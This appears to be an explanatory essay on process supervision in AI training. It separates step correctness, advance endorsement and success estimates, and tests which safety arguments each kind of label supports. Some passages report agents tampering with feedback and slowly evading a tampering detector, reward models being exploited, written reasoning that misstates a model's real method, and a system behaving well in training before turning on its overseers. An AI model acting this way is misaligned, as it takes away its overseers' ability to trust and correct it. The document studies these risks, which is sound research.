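# Step correctness and human endorsement of methods in process supervision

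## Two claims a step label can make

Process supervision means training or scoring an AI system with feedback on each intermediate step of its work, while outcome supervision uses feedback on the final result only. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics problems, where a language model writes a solution line by line and people or other models mark the lines. Some of those researchers recommend process supervision as a safety measure because they expect it to keep a system to methods that people understand and would accept. The marks support that expectation only if the markers were judging the method, and markers can easily be judging something else.

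*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a short solution that shows the difficulty. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times whenever he goes out and goes out three times a day. The language model first multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6 masks a day. Then it writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets 12, which is the right answer.

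The multiplication in the second step is right, but the sentence around it is false. The plan, to multiply masks per day by the number of days, is one teachers would recommend. One marker could therefore tick the step for its plan and another could mark it wrong for its wording, without disagreeing about anything. A third marker, in a hurry, could tick it because the final answer of 12 matches the answer key.

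Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind count this solution as a trace error, meaning that its final answer is right but at least one step is wrong. They chose it as an unusually bad example, but trace errors are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier's 2025 survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cites a 2024 benchmark in which up to 51.8% of correct-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning.

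### Reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize the total reward over the whole task, so an early action can be reinforced because of something that happens much later. When a language model solves a problem, each written step can count as an action.

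Because people cannot mark every step of every attempt, developers train a second model to predict the marks and use its scores as the reward or to choose among finished solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, warns that PRMs can be biased and miscalibrated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit them.

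In the DeepMind experiments, the PRM and the ORM read the same text and both gave a score at every step. They differed only in what their training labels meant. The ORM's label at each step was whether the whole solution ended in the reference answer, so its score halfway through estimated the chance that the solution would reach that answer. The PRM's label was a human judgment of whether the steps so far were correct.

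### Step correctness

Step correctness is the claim that a step is true, or follows from the problem and the steps before it. Technical papers usually use step labels in this sense. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a process label is 1 if the step is valid given the preceding steps and 0 otherwise. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines process supervision as a setting where the learner observes a validity label for every step and can treat it as ground truth. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but it is a strong one to make about any real set of labels.

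Whether a step is correct does not depend on anyone's approval, and a program can sometimes settle it without human judgement. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends using mechanical checks of validity where possible, rather than judgements of plausibility. Such checks include redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker and replaying an agent's calls to its tools.

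The "or" in the definition matters once a solution contains an error. A question from a 2024 school examination in England asks students to average forty values, with fifteen counted as 7.2, eighteen as 7.6 and seven as 8. Suppose a student writes that 15 × 7.2 is 118 (it is 108), then adds 136.8 and 56 to get 310.8. The addition follows from the student's earlier working, but 310.8 is the wrong total for the forty values. The examination's mark scheme, AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), defines "follow through" marks, which reward correct working after an earlier mistake. Dataset builders often avoid the problem by stopping at the first error. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define the ground truth for a solution as the position of its first wrong step, reasoning that correctness may become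 ambiguous after that point.

### Advance endorsement

Advance endorsement is the claim that a person would approve of a method before anyone carries it out, without knowing its result. The research organisation Ought gave an early statement of the idea. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) includes the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. The adviser learns to pick actions that look good "in hindsight", as measured by returns, if it is trained on outcomes, but imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor "in foresight" if it is trained on process.

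Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* describes an employee who proposes steps in a project and a boss who occasionally picks one and audits how good it seems "without executing it". If the step is an email, the boss reads the draft and decides whether sending it would be right for the project at that point. The recipient's reply can affect this decision only through the boss's guess about what it would be.

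A boss who endorses an action in advance can still work hard to predict its results. Ought would give its supervisor AI tools for a thorough evaluation beforehand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that relies on this kind of approval. The approval can draw on prediction markets and entire research projects, but it can't depend on direct observation of what the action caused.

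Endorsement also depends on who gives it. The product of 15 and 7.2 is 108 whoever marks the step, but two competent engineers may well disagree about which of two designs to try. A label that records advance endorsement is incomplete unless it includes who gave the endorsement and what that person knew at the time.

In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use to evaluate reasoning steps into four groups: groundedness (the step is true to the information given), validity (it contains no error of inference or calculation), coherence (it does not rely on something the solution has yet to introduce) and utility (it contributes to reaching the right answer). Step correctness covers groundedness and validity. Advance endorsement has no group of its own. Utility comes closest, but researchers usually test utility against the correct answer or a correct solution,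 not against a person's prior view of the method.

Yet the safety case for process supervision tends to mention endorsement. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, says its labellers marked the correctness of each step. But it also lists, as an advantage of process supervision, that the method rewards a model for following a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". This change of wording matters because the two claims do not always hold together.

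### How the claims come apart

A step can be false even when its method deserves approval. The student who wrote 118 for 108 had the right plan, which was to multiply each value by its count, add the products and divide by forty. AQA gives the first method mark on that question even if one of the three products is wrong.

Examination boards have long marked the two separately. Under Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance*, candidates earn method marks for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it", and can earn accuracy marks only if they have earned the relevant method marks. A correct number that plainly comes from wrong working therefore earns no accuracy mark. Method marks are still not quite endorsement in advance, because the examiner reads a finished script and already has the answers. AQA defines them by whether the method "could lead to a correct answer", which is a weaker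 test than whether a sensible person would have chosen it.

A reasonable attempt can also fail without containing a mistake. To solve x² − 2x − 13 = 0, many students would begin by looking for two whole numbers whose product is −13 and whose sum is −2, which is quick and often works on textbook equations. Here the only candidates are 1 with −13 and −1 with 13, and their sums are −12 and 12, so the search fails and the student has to use the quadratic formula, which gives 1 ± √14. Most teachers would have approved of the search before it began, and its failure is no reason to change their minds. Step correctness hardly applies to the decision to search, because "try to factorise" is a proposal, and a proposal is neither true nor false. A good deal of what an AI agent does outside mathematics also consists of proposals, such as to open a file, ask a particular person or run the cheaper experiment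 first.

In the reverse case, a step is true but belongs to a method nobody would approve. Suppose the task is to prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real numbers. A solver tries 1 and 2, which gives 5 ≥ 4, then 3 and 5, which gives 34 ≥ 30, and concludes that the inequality always holds. Both checks and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion does not follow from the checks, so the method is worthless as a proof. The judging instructions in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) allow special values as illustration but flag them when they replace the proof. The judge therefore has to consider what a step is for, because a true step can still be flagged. Farquhar and colleagues built a programming task with the same structure, in which a model can write software tests that are correct but far too easy to pass.

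Correct steps can also be pointless. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an 86-step solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to a simple question about the domain of log x², and classes all but one of the steps (98.84%) as redundant. In the redundant steps, the model derives the same conclusion again from other angles, considers which base the logarithm has, tries another reading of the notation and returns to its original answer. Repeating a correct statement doesn't make it incorrect, but a reviewer who might well approve of one check beforehand would probably not approve of 85.

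Some labelling schemes account for such steps. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) trains a model to assign each step a probability for each of three labels: positive (correct and contributing to the solution), neutral (correct without making progress) and negative (incorrect). A step's validity score is the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability alone, so a pointless step can have a perfect validity score. Anyone who keeps only the validity score, or merges the neutral and positive labels when preparing the data, can no longer tell pointless steps from those that contribute to the solution.

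### The success estimate

Many step labels make neither claim. A success estimate is a label giving the chance that work continued from this step reaches the accepted final answer. For a solution whose steps so far are $s_1, \dots, s_t$, and a model $M$ that will write the remainder, it is

$$q_t = P(\text{final answer is the accepted one} \mid \text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_t, M).$$

The usual way to estimate it is to let $M$ finish the solution several times and count how often $M$ succeeds. Each continuation is called a rollout.

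The estimate depends on the completing model $M$ as well as on the step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a model trained on these labels learns $M$'s potential to reach the answer, not whether the current step is correct. A correct opening to a problem that $M$ never solves gets an estimate of zero, but the same opening can get a high estimate from a stronger $M$. Incorrect steps can also get high estimates. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, observe that completing models can reach correct answers from incorrect steps and incorrect answers from correct ones. Once 12 appears in the Tyrion solution, almost any continuation will end in 12, despite the false sentence.

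A high success estimate also doesn't mean that a human would have endorsed the step in advance. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players first took for a blunder and after the game understood to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was. A good estimate of AlphaGo's winning chances would have favoured the move, even though a human expert asked in advance would not have. In Go, such a move is simply a success, because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the measure of success is flawed, an action that scores well but that no expert would have approved could be a discovery or a way of gaming the measure.

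Readers can't tell from the name of a dataset or model which claim its labels make. Zhang and colleagues would reserve "PRM" for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call models that estimate future success "value models". But Gadetsky and colleagues note that the literature sometimes defines PRMs as models that estimate future success.

### Three things called the result

To endorse a method in advance, a person must not know "the result", which can mean three things. It can be the problem's reference answer (12 masks), which exists before anyone attempts a solution. It can also be the answer this solution reached, which could have been 12 or 7. Or it can be the effect of an action in the world, such as what the recipient did after reading the email.

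A marker who has the answer key but has read only three lines of a solution does not know what answer it will reach, while one who has read the whole solution without the key does not know whether its answer is right. Only a marker who has both the key and the full solution can tell that it succeeded, and that marker may be tempted to excuse a strange step because the final answer is correct. The PRM800K labellers, for example, had reference answers but no reference solutions.

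Uesato and colleagues note that the distinction between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, but that the only actions in their school problems are reasoning steps. A step such as a written multiplication has no effects in the world that a labeller could observe. An email or a product launch, by contrast, usually has no reference answer, so what happens afterwards is the only result. A mathematics labeller with the answer key has no consequences to observe, and so trivially follows Farquhar and colleagues' rule against observing them. But the labeller has still seen the answer, and therefore does not judge the method blind.

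### Four questions for any label

Four questions bring out which claim a given label makes.

1. What is judged? It may be a statement, which can be true or false, or a method, which can be wise or foolish.
2. Who judges? It may be an expert, a paid labeller or another model. With a success estimate nobody judges the step at all, and the label comes from counting.
3. When? The judge may see a proposal before anyone acts on it, a step as soon as it appears, or the finished work.
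4. With what knowledge of the result? The judge may know the reference answer, the answer reached, the effects in the world, or none of them.

The last question is the easiest to overlook when the judge is human, because a person marking individual steps looks like process supervision whatever the marks are based on. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that someone evaluating intermediate steps could be judging the steps themselves or deferring to an evaluation of how they turned out.

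## What each safety argument needs from a label

Researchers have given five main reasons for thinking process supervision is safer than outcome supervision. It avoids measures of success that a system can game, removes the incentive to tamper with feedback, produces reasoning that people can read, exposes wrong reasoning behind right answers, and works on tasks whose results arrive too late to train on. Only the fourth argument, about wrong reasoning behind right answers, holds if the labels record nothing but step correctness. This difference is easy to miss because papers often give several of the reasons at once.

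### Gamed outcome measures

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought published their case for process supervision in April 2022, and both DeepMind and OpenAI later cited it. Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision to outcome supervision.

1. Developers cannot specify a goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on proxies, which do not fully separate what is good from what seems good.
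2. A capable enough system will raise the proxy by whatever route is easiest, including compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.
3. If people judge each action by whether it is the right thing to do, and ignore how it turned out, the system gains nothing from a high reading on the proxy.
4. Supervising the process therefore removes the incentive to game outcome measures.

Ought's business adviser learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight or in foresight, depending on its training. Suppose it proposes shipping unordered stock to distributors in the last week of March and taking it back in April. Every statement in the proposal may be true: the warehouse has the stock, the distributors will accept it, and reported revenue for the quarter will rise by $2 million. Someone checking step correctness would then have to pass the whole proposal, but an honest manager who heard the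 plan beforehand would refuse it.

So step correctness does not support the argument, and using it here could do harm. "Ship the stock" is a proposal, so a labeller who must mark it correct or incorrect needs some standard other than truth, and the obvious one is whether it would work. For this adviser, "work" means raising revenue, so the label ends up tracking revenue, the measure it was supposed to replace.

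Advance endorsement does much better, provided the outcome measure does not influence training in any other way. Ought also describes an adviser halfway along the spectrum, which imitates actions that people chose in advance but uses an opaque predictor of long-term metrics to pick among several that look about equally good. The predictor can still select actions that game the metric, but only from the set that people already find acceptable. How safe this is depends on how much harm the actions in that set can do.

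Approval is also a proxy, since a supervisor approves of what seems good. Ought would make the judgement easier by giving the supervisor AI tools and by dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. If the question is whether to take iron supplements, the short tasks might be to clarify the question, search for studies, discard any that are not randomized trials or have a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest.

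A part of a system can keep its name while training changes what it does. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training optimizes all three together for reward, so that network need only compute whatever helps to predict rewarding moves. Written steps could change in the same way. After enough training on final results, a line that began as an estimate of demand could become whatever text makes a high final score more likely. Endorsements collected before that training would be poor evidence about the steps written after it.

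Ought hoped that process-based systems might resist this drift, because a component that evaluates proposed changes would reject any that blurred the roles of the parts. A commenter on Ought's post asked why maintainers would add such a check when they would be under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. The commenter thought economics was a more likely defence, because a robot arm built from a generic vision network and a generic action network might be cheaper than one trained from scratch. A reply pointed out that maintainers have their own reason to be cautious, since a system optimized only for outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

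Another commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe. Thousands of lines of hand-written code can be harder to predict than a learned system whose training objective is known, so people might do better to spend their scarce attention on specifying the outcome. This seems the more serious objection for anyone collecting step labels, because a reviewer can approve each of a thousand functions and still have little idea what they will do together.

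### Approval-directed agents

Ought gives most of the credit to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer, after thinking at length, would rate each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer thinks about consequences when rating actions, but never has to write down a goal for the agent.

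Christiano expected this design's failures to be mild. An apathetic overseer would produce a listless agent, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong goal could work hard against its users. But the agent's choices are limited by the overseer's judgement as well as its own, so at chess it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good.

One of Christiano's examples shows that endorsement in advance can still teach an agent to take a bad gamble, even when the ratings are accurate. An agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying, so the agent drives.

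The overseer could instead judge by what the agent knew, or make the ratings reflect the stakes. If the overseer rates an unnecessary wait at 0.995 because it wastes only a little time, then staying has an expected rating of about 0.995, which is higher than the expected rating for driving. A label with only two values, right and wrong, can't reflect the stakes in this way. A marker who knows the answer is in much the same position as this overseer, and ticking a lucky guess is like giving a 1 for crossing.

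### Tampering with the feedback

Even a supervisor with excellent judgement gives useless feedback if the system can alter that feedback. Uesato and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could learn to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate individual actions instead, the assistant may still nudge them, but a change in their preferences next month cannot raise the reward for what it did today.

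This argument's two premises are that training reinforces each action only through that action's own reward (myopic optimization) and that nothing the action causes can change that reward. If both hold, training will not reinforce tampering for the reward it would earn. Neither premise depends on whether the label measures correctness or approval. A proof checker's verdict can serve as the label if the system cannot interfere with the checker, but even a thoughtful user's approval is unsuitable if the user gives it at the end of the month, after the system has nudged them.

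Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, worked out a formal version. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $k$ in situation $s$. The system then does something, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and any tampering in that state adds an offset $c_{s'}$ to the rating. The system therefore observes

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

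In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor rates the action the system took, so an action that inflates ratings also inflates its own rating. One way to prevent this is to have the system describe each action, wait for a rating and only then act. This is the simplest form of advance endorsement, but it requires a person to respond at every step. The 2020 paper proposes *decoupled approval*, in which the system draws two actions independently from its current policy (its probabilities of choosing each action). It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training then uses the rating to adjust only the probability of $k$.

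Suppose that helping the user deserves a rating of 1, pressing a button deserves 0, the button adds 10 to the next rating, and the system chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, the observed rating is 1 for helping and 10 for pressing. With decoupling, the system presses the button half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the average observed rating is 1 + 5 = 6 for helping and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing. Helping is rated higher by 1, the same margin as without the button's effect.

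The general proof is short. Policy-gradient training, a standard method, changes the system's parameters in proportion to the rating times $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, where $\pi(k \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $k$ and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the expected change splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

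The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to one. The offset therefore drops out, and the tampering does not change training on average.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where feedback passes through movable blocks that an agent can disturb. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12%, compared with 6% for an agent whose feedback was out of its reach, so much of the decoupled agents' tampering was probably accidental. An agent trained myopically on approval, without decoupling, tampered when a block lay on its route but did not seek blocks out. The researchers also tried a learned tampering detector, but the agent eventually evaded it by moving the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

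In these results, the approval came from a program rather than people, and it was accurate by design. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating in a given state by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails when an action raises the ratings of queries about that same action. The proof covers the assistant that nudges its users if the nudging makes them rate everything more generously, but not if it makes them prefer the assistant's own kind of advice, because the ratings for that advice then rise more than others and the offset no longer cancels.

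Decoupling removes a reward for tampering without adding a penalty. In the experiments, the evaluator did not try to recognize or penalize tampering. Step-correctness labels could also remove the reward if the system had no influence over them, but they would not discourage it from pressing the button, because "pressing this will add ten points" is true and would be marked correct. Deterring the action requires a supervisor who understands it and disapproves. Decoupling makes that judgement harder, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, because the supervisor must often rate an action the system did not take and imagine what would have followed.

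### Readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says process supervision has an alignment benefit as well as better results, because it trains a model to produce a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) that humans endorse and encourages the model to follow a "human-approved process". In the accompanying paper, Lightman and colleagues also call process supervision "inherently safer", because it rewards aligned reasoning directly rather than using outcomes as a proxy for it.

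The reasoning behind these claims seems to be that people give good marks to steps they understand and accept, and that training on those marks leads a model to write such steps. If those steps are also the method the model uses, people can see that method and have approved it.

Step correctness supports part of this safety argument. A person has to understand a line to check it, so correctness labels from people should favour readable text, though labels from a proof checker need not. Correctness labels don't show whether the labeller approves of the process, so somebody has to ask the labeller about the approach.

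Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used reward models to choose among its attempts. They deliberately left further training of that model with reinforcement learning to later work. Their results therefore show that step labels help to select good solutions. The experiment did not test whether such labels train a model to follow an approved process, though that is a reasonable prediction.

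The assumption that the written steps are the method the model used is the hardest to justify. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a written chain of reasoning does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations of a large neural network. They considered this especially important where a model might deceive. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He argues that a series of printed steps looks like a process, but each step is itself the outcome of a computation nobody has seen. Viewed this way, he says, the name "process-based" is "almost a shell game".

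No label on the text can show whether the system chose the way the text describes. A purchasing system might pick a supplier because reviewers tend to like familiar names, then write an accurate price comparison that happens to favour the same supplier. A reviewer could confirm every figure and sincerely approve of choosing suppliers by price, even though the system did not choose that way. To find out, someone would have to intervene, for example by altering a price in the written comparison and checking whether the choice changes. Designers can also build the system so that its choice has to depend on the text. Uesato and colleagues make an exception to their warning for strictly modular systems. For a similar reason, Ought wants to limit how much opaque computation happens inside each component.

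### Hidden errors

Step-correctness labels can catch trace errors (wrong steps behind right answers) that a check of the final answer cannot detect. This argument requires only that the labels record whether each step is correct and that the labeller checks well.

DeepMind's researchers counted trace errors separately from wrong answers because their safety concern was errors that pass an easy automatic check. A tutoring program, for instance, can discard solutions with wrong answers before a student sees them, but it can't easily discard a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. In 2022, the researchers found that such errors in school mathematics were more common after training on final answers alone than after training on worked solutions.

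Faithfulness matters much less here than for readable reasoning, because a false line misleads the student whether or not the model relied on it. Endorsing a method in advance helps little. A teacher who approves a plan to multiply, add and divide cannot know that the solver will write 118 instead of 108.

The argument is weaker when writers extend it from errors to misconduct. Lightman and colleagues describe reaching a correct answer through incorrect reasoning as misaligned behaviour, which process supervision has helped to reduce. This description is reasonable in mathematics, where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect other domains to differ, because undesirable behaviour there, such as manipulation that increases the satisfaction users report, may help to produce a highly rated result. A manipulative message can consist entirely of true sentences,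 each following sensibly from the last, so a labeller looking for errors would find none.

### Results that arrive too late

Ought's other main argument is about usefulness as much as safety. Developers can easily measure whether a video kept someone watching or a short conversation persuaded them. The long-term effects of a vaccine, a government policy or a programme of AI safety research are expensive or impossible to measure. If AI systems can learn only from results, they will become good at persuasion and engagement sooner than at long-range forecasting and planning. People can judge the steps of long tasks without waiting for the results, so Ought concludes that supervising those steps would let AI help with the tasks that matter more.

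The conclusion also requires that steps that look good now add up to a good result later. Ought's examples suggest that they sometimes do. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from minerals that record past reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

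For the stone tools, step correctness might be enough. If the magnetic reading and the dating of the layer are right, and the tools really belong to that layer, then the date is right. A policy adviser must also decide which question to study first and which risk to accept, and someone with good foresight has to endorse those choices in advance. The telescope depends less purely on foresight than it appears to, because engineers can test modules on the ground, and much of their confidence comes from how similar parts behaved before. Someone forecasting consequences thirty years ahead has far fewer such tests to learn from.

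Success estimates are no substitute on these tasks, because nobody has an accepted answer to compare the rollouts with.

### Karnofsky's version

A few months after Ought's post, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, included process-based supervision among the measures an AI company might take in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He got the idea mainly from Christiano. Byrnes at first thought it was the same as Ought's idea, and learned that it was different through a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky.

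As Byrnes explains it, the system thinks for a limited period in a sealed environment, with no internet access and nobody to talk to. It then proposes a step, carries it out and starts again. Auditors judge a small fraction of the proposals before the system carries them out. Training updates the system only on what it did since completing the previous step, so no training signal passes through a period when the system acted on the world and benefited from the consequences.

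Karnofsky's version differs from Ought's mainly in what people must understand. Ought wants comprehensible parts and little opaque computation. Karnofsky's system may brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, as long as it stays sealed off and the auditors can judge the email it proposes to send. His version therefore requires people to endorse proposals in advance, along with sealed thinking and myopic optimization, but it does not require the written steps to be the system's real method.

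Karnofsky's version also addresses only one of the two ways Byrnes describes in which a system could come to seek power. In that one, the system gains a little money or influence during training without anyone noticing, does better at its task as a result, and training reinforces the habit until it is dangerous. Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version works against this gradual path. It does not address the other, in which the system behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on its overseers. Even on the gradual path, auditors will still reward some proposals that look better than they are, and a system may learn to write slanted explanations. Karnofsky does not consider this the kind of habit that ends in a loss of human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

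The two disagree about how much this achieves. Karnofsky thinks trouble is more likely to come from rewarding a system for pursuing unintended outcomes than from a system developing unintended goals under good feedback. Byrnes still considers those unintended goals a massive problem, because a system has to form expectations about the future to predict what auditors will approve, and it may come to care about the future too. He assumes that advanced AI will learn by a particular kind of reinforcement learning, roughly as the human brain does over a lifetime, and warns that the conclusions may not apply to language models.

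Byrnes's main complaint is that auditing takes too much work. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The idea might be excellent, but the auditor has not been following the design. Byrnes argues that the audit would have to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from perhaps a million similar ones, not just check that a proposal is sensible, because the system optimizes only for the audit result. To do that, the auditor would have to repeat a good part of the project. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could get anything significant done.

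Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an "alignment tax". Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a negative tax for process supervision in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. This looks like the opposite of Byrnes's conclusion, but the two concern different kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues were selecting solutions to problems with known answers, where correct steps tend to lead to correct results and a labeller can check each line from what is already on the page. Byrnes is writing about someone with less context than the system approving its actions, and allows that the tax on present-day systems may be zero or negative. OpenAI's result is encouraging evidence that requiring correct steps need not reduce performance in mathematics, but it leaves open whether requiring advance endorsement would.

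### The requirements side by side

| Argument | Is step correctness enough? | Is advance endorsement enough? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measures get gamed | No. A plan to game the measure can consist of true statements. | Only with the further conditions | The endorser understands the proposal, and the outcome measure does not steer training by another route. |
| Systems tamper with feedback | Only with the further conditions | Only with the further conditions | Optimization is myopic, and an action's effects cannot change its own label. |
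| People can read and approve the reasoning | No. Checks by people favour readable steps but do not show approval of the method. | Only with the further condition | The written steps are the method the system uses. |
| Right answers hide wrong reasoning | Yes, if the checking is accurate | No. Approval of a plan comes before any slip in carrying it out. | None |
| Results arrive too late | For chains of inference that someone can check line by line | For choices and plans, with the further conditions | The endorser has good foresight, and good steps add up to a good result. |
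| Karnofsky's version: training reinforces power-seeking by accident | No | Only with the further conditions | The system thinks in a sealed environment, and optimization is myopic. |

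## DeepMind's 2022 labels for school mathematics

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions and whole-number answers. Their best system got 12.7% of the answers wrong, a record at the time. That result is now out of date. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems drawn mostly from GSM8K and a harder collection, and every model solved at least 94.7% of them. The 2022 labels are still worth examining because their definition combines two tests that can give different results.

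### The labelling task

Each labeller saw the problem, GSM8K's worked solution and a solution written by DeepMind's model. Labellers had to identify the first step in the model's solution that contained a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step".

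The researchers turned each verdict into a label for every step of the solution. They labeled the steps before the major mistake "correct", and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". The final training set has 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The number of human verdicts is much closer to 1,560, because the position of the major mistake determines all the labels for a solution, and nobody had to judge the steps after it.

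To make the most of a small budget, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and had people label three solutions to each. The solutions were therefore not a typical sample, though some of them were still right.

### Truth and reachability

The first half of the definition tests whether the step is true, which is plain step correctness. The second half tests whether the step can still lead to the answer, which the labeller already knows.

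The face-mask solution shows how the two tests interact. Its first step, 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, passes both. The second step passes the reachability test because it produces the right answer, 12, but it fails the truth test because it includes the false statement that there are 2 days in a day. Failing one test is enough to make the step a major mistake. The last line, which gives 12 as the answer, is also "incorrect" because it comes after the mistake. The step labels are therefore correct, incorrect, incorrect, whereas an ORM's training labels for the same three lines would all be "correct".

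Reachability matters most for plans. Suppose the solution had begun, "Find the masks for one day, then halve that number." The truth test doesn't apply to a plan, but this one fails on reachability because anyone who follows it gets 3 and has to abandon it to reach 12. A sensible plan, such as searching for whole-number factors of x² − 2x − 13, could also fail on reachability if a labeller regards giving up the search as "undoing" a step.

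Unlike a success estimate, reachability does not depend on which model continues the solution. It is closer to the examiners' test of whether a method could lead to a correct answer.

Later labelling schemes have leaned towards one test or the other. The annotation manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023) defines positive and neutral steps as those from which the correct final output "remains attainable". In a prompt from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a model judge must decide whether a step is itself correct, even if later reasoning reaches the right answer. A step counts as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it.

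### How far the labellers agreed

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate labellers on solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and accepted the 21 who got at least three out of four right. For a fifth of the training problems, two people labelled each problem independently. The researchers then discarded all the work of four labellers who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, and removed problems that labellers had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of the data.

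In the remaining data, pairs of labellers agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that both figures are slightly inflated, because they come from the same solutions the researchers used to decide whose work to discard.

Agreement was much worse on solutions with right answers, which are the only ones that count towards trace error. Here pairs of labellers agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. The formula shows why:

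$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Setting $p_o = 0.87$ and $\kappa = 0.34$ gives $p_e \approx 0.80$. Most of these solutions were sound, so two people who ticked nearly everything would agree about 80% of the time without reading a word. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake behind it, while a faulty step on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

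The paper prints five randomly chosen trace errors, and they don't inspire much confidence in the labels. Two are plain mistakes. One solution has a boat taking on 0.2 litres of water every ten feet instead of every foot, and another changes the number of boys from 30 to 3. The third is a blank line, which the researchers would have accepted. In the fourth, the labeller rejected 60 × $0.10 = $6, perhaps because the calculator expression beside it reads 0.1000000000000002. In the fifth, a baker sold 65 crates of bread against a target of 120, and the marked line subtracts the shortfall of 55 from 120 to get the 65 crates sold, which is roundabout but correct.

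People generally have trouble spotting flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. Sun and colleagues asked 195 American adults to grade solutions to GSM8K problems, including some with deliberately flawed reasoning but a correct answer. The participants judged 74.5% of those correctly, compared with 83.1% of fully sound solutions and 80.3% of solutions with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. When the flaw was a missing step, they did little better than chance.

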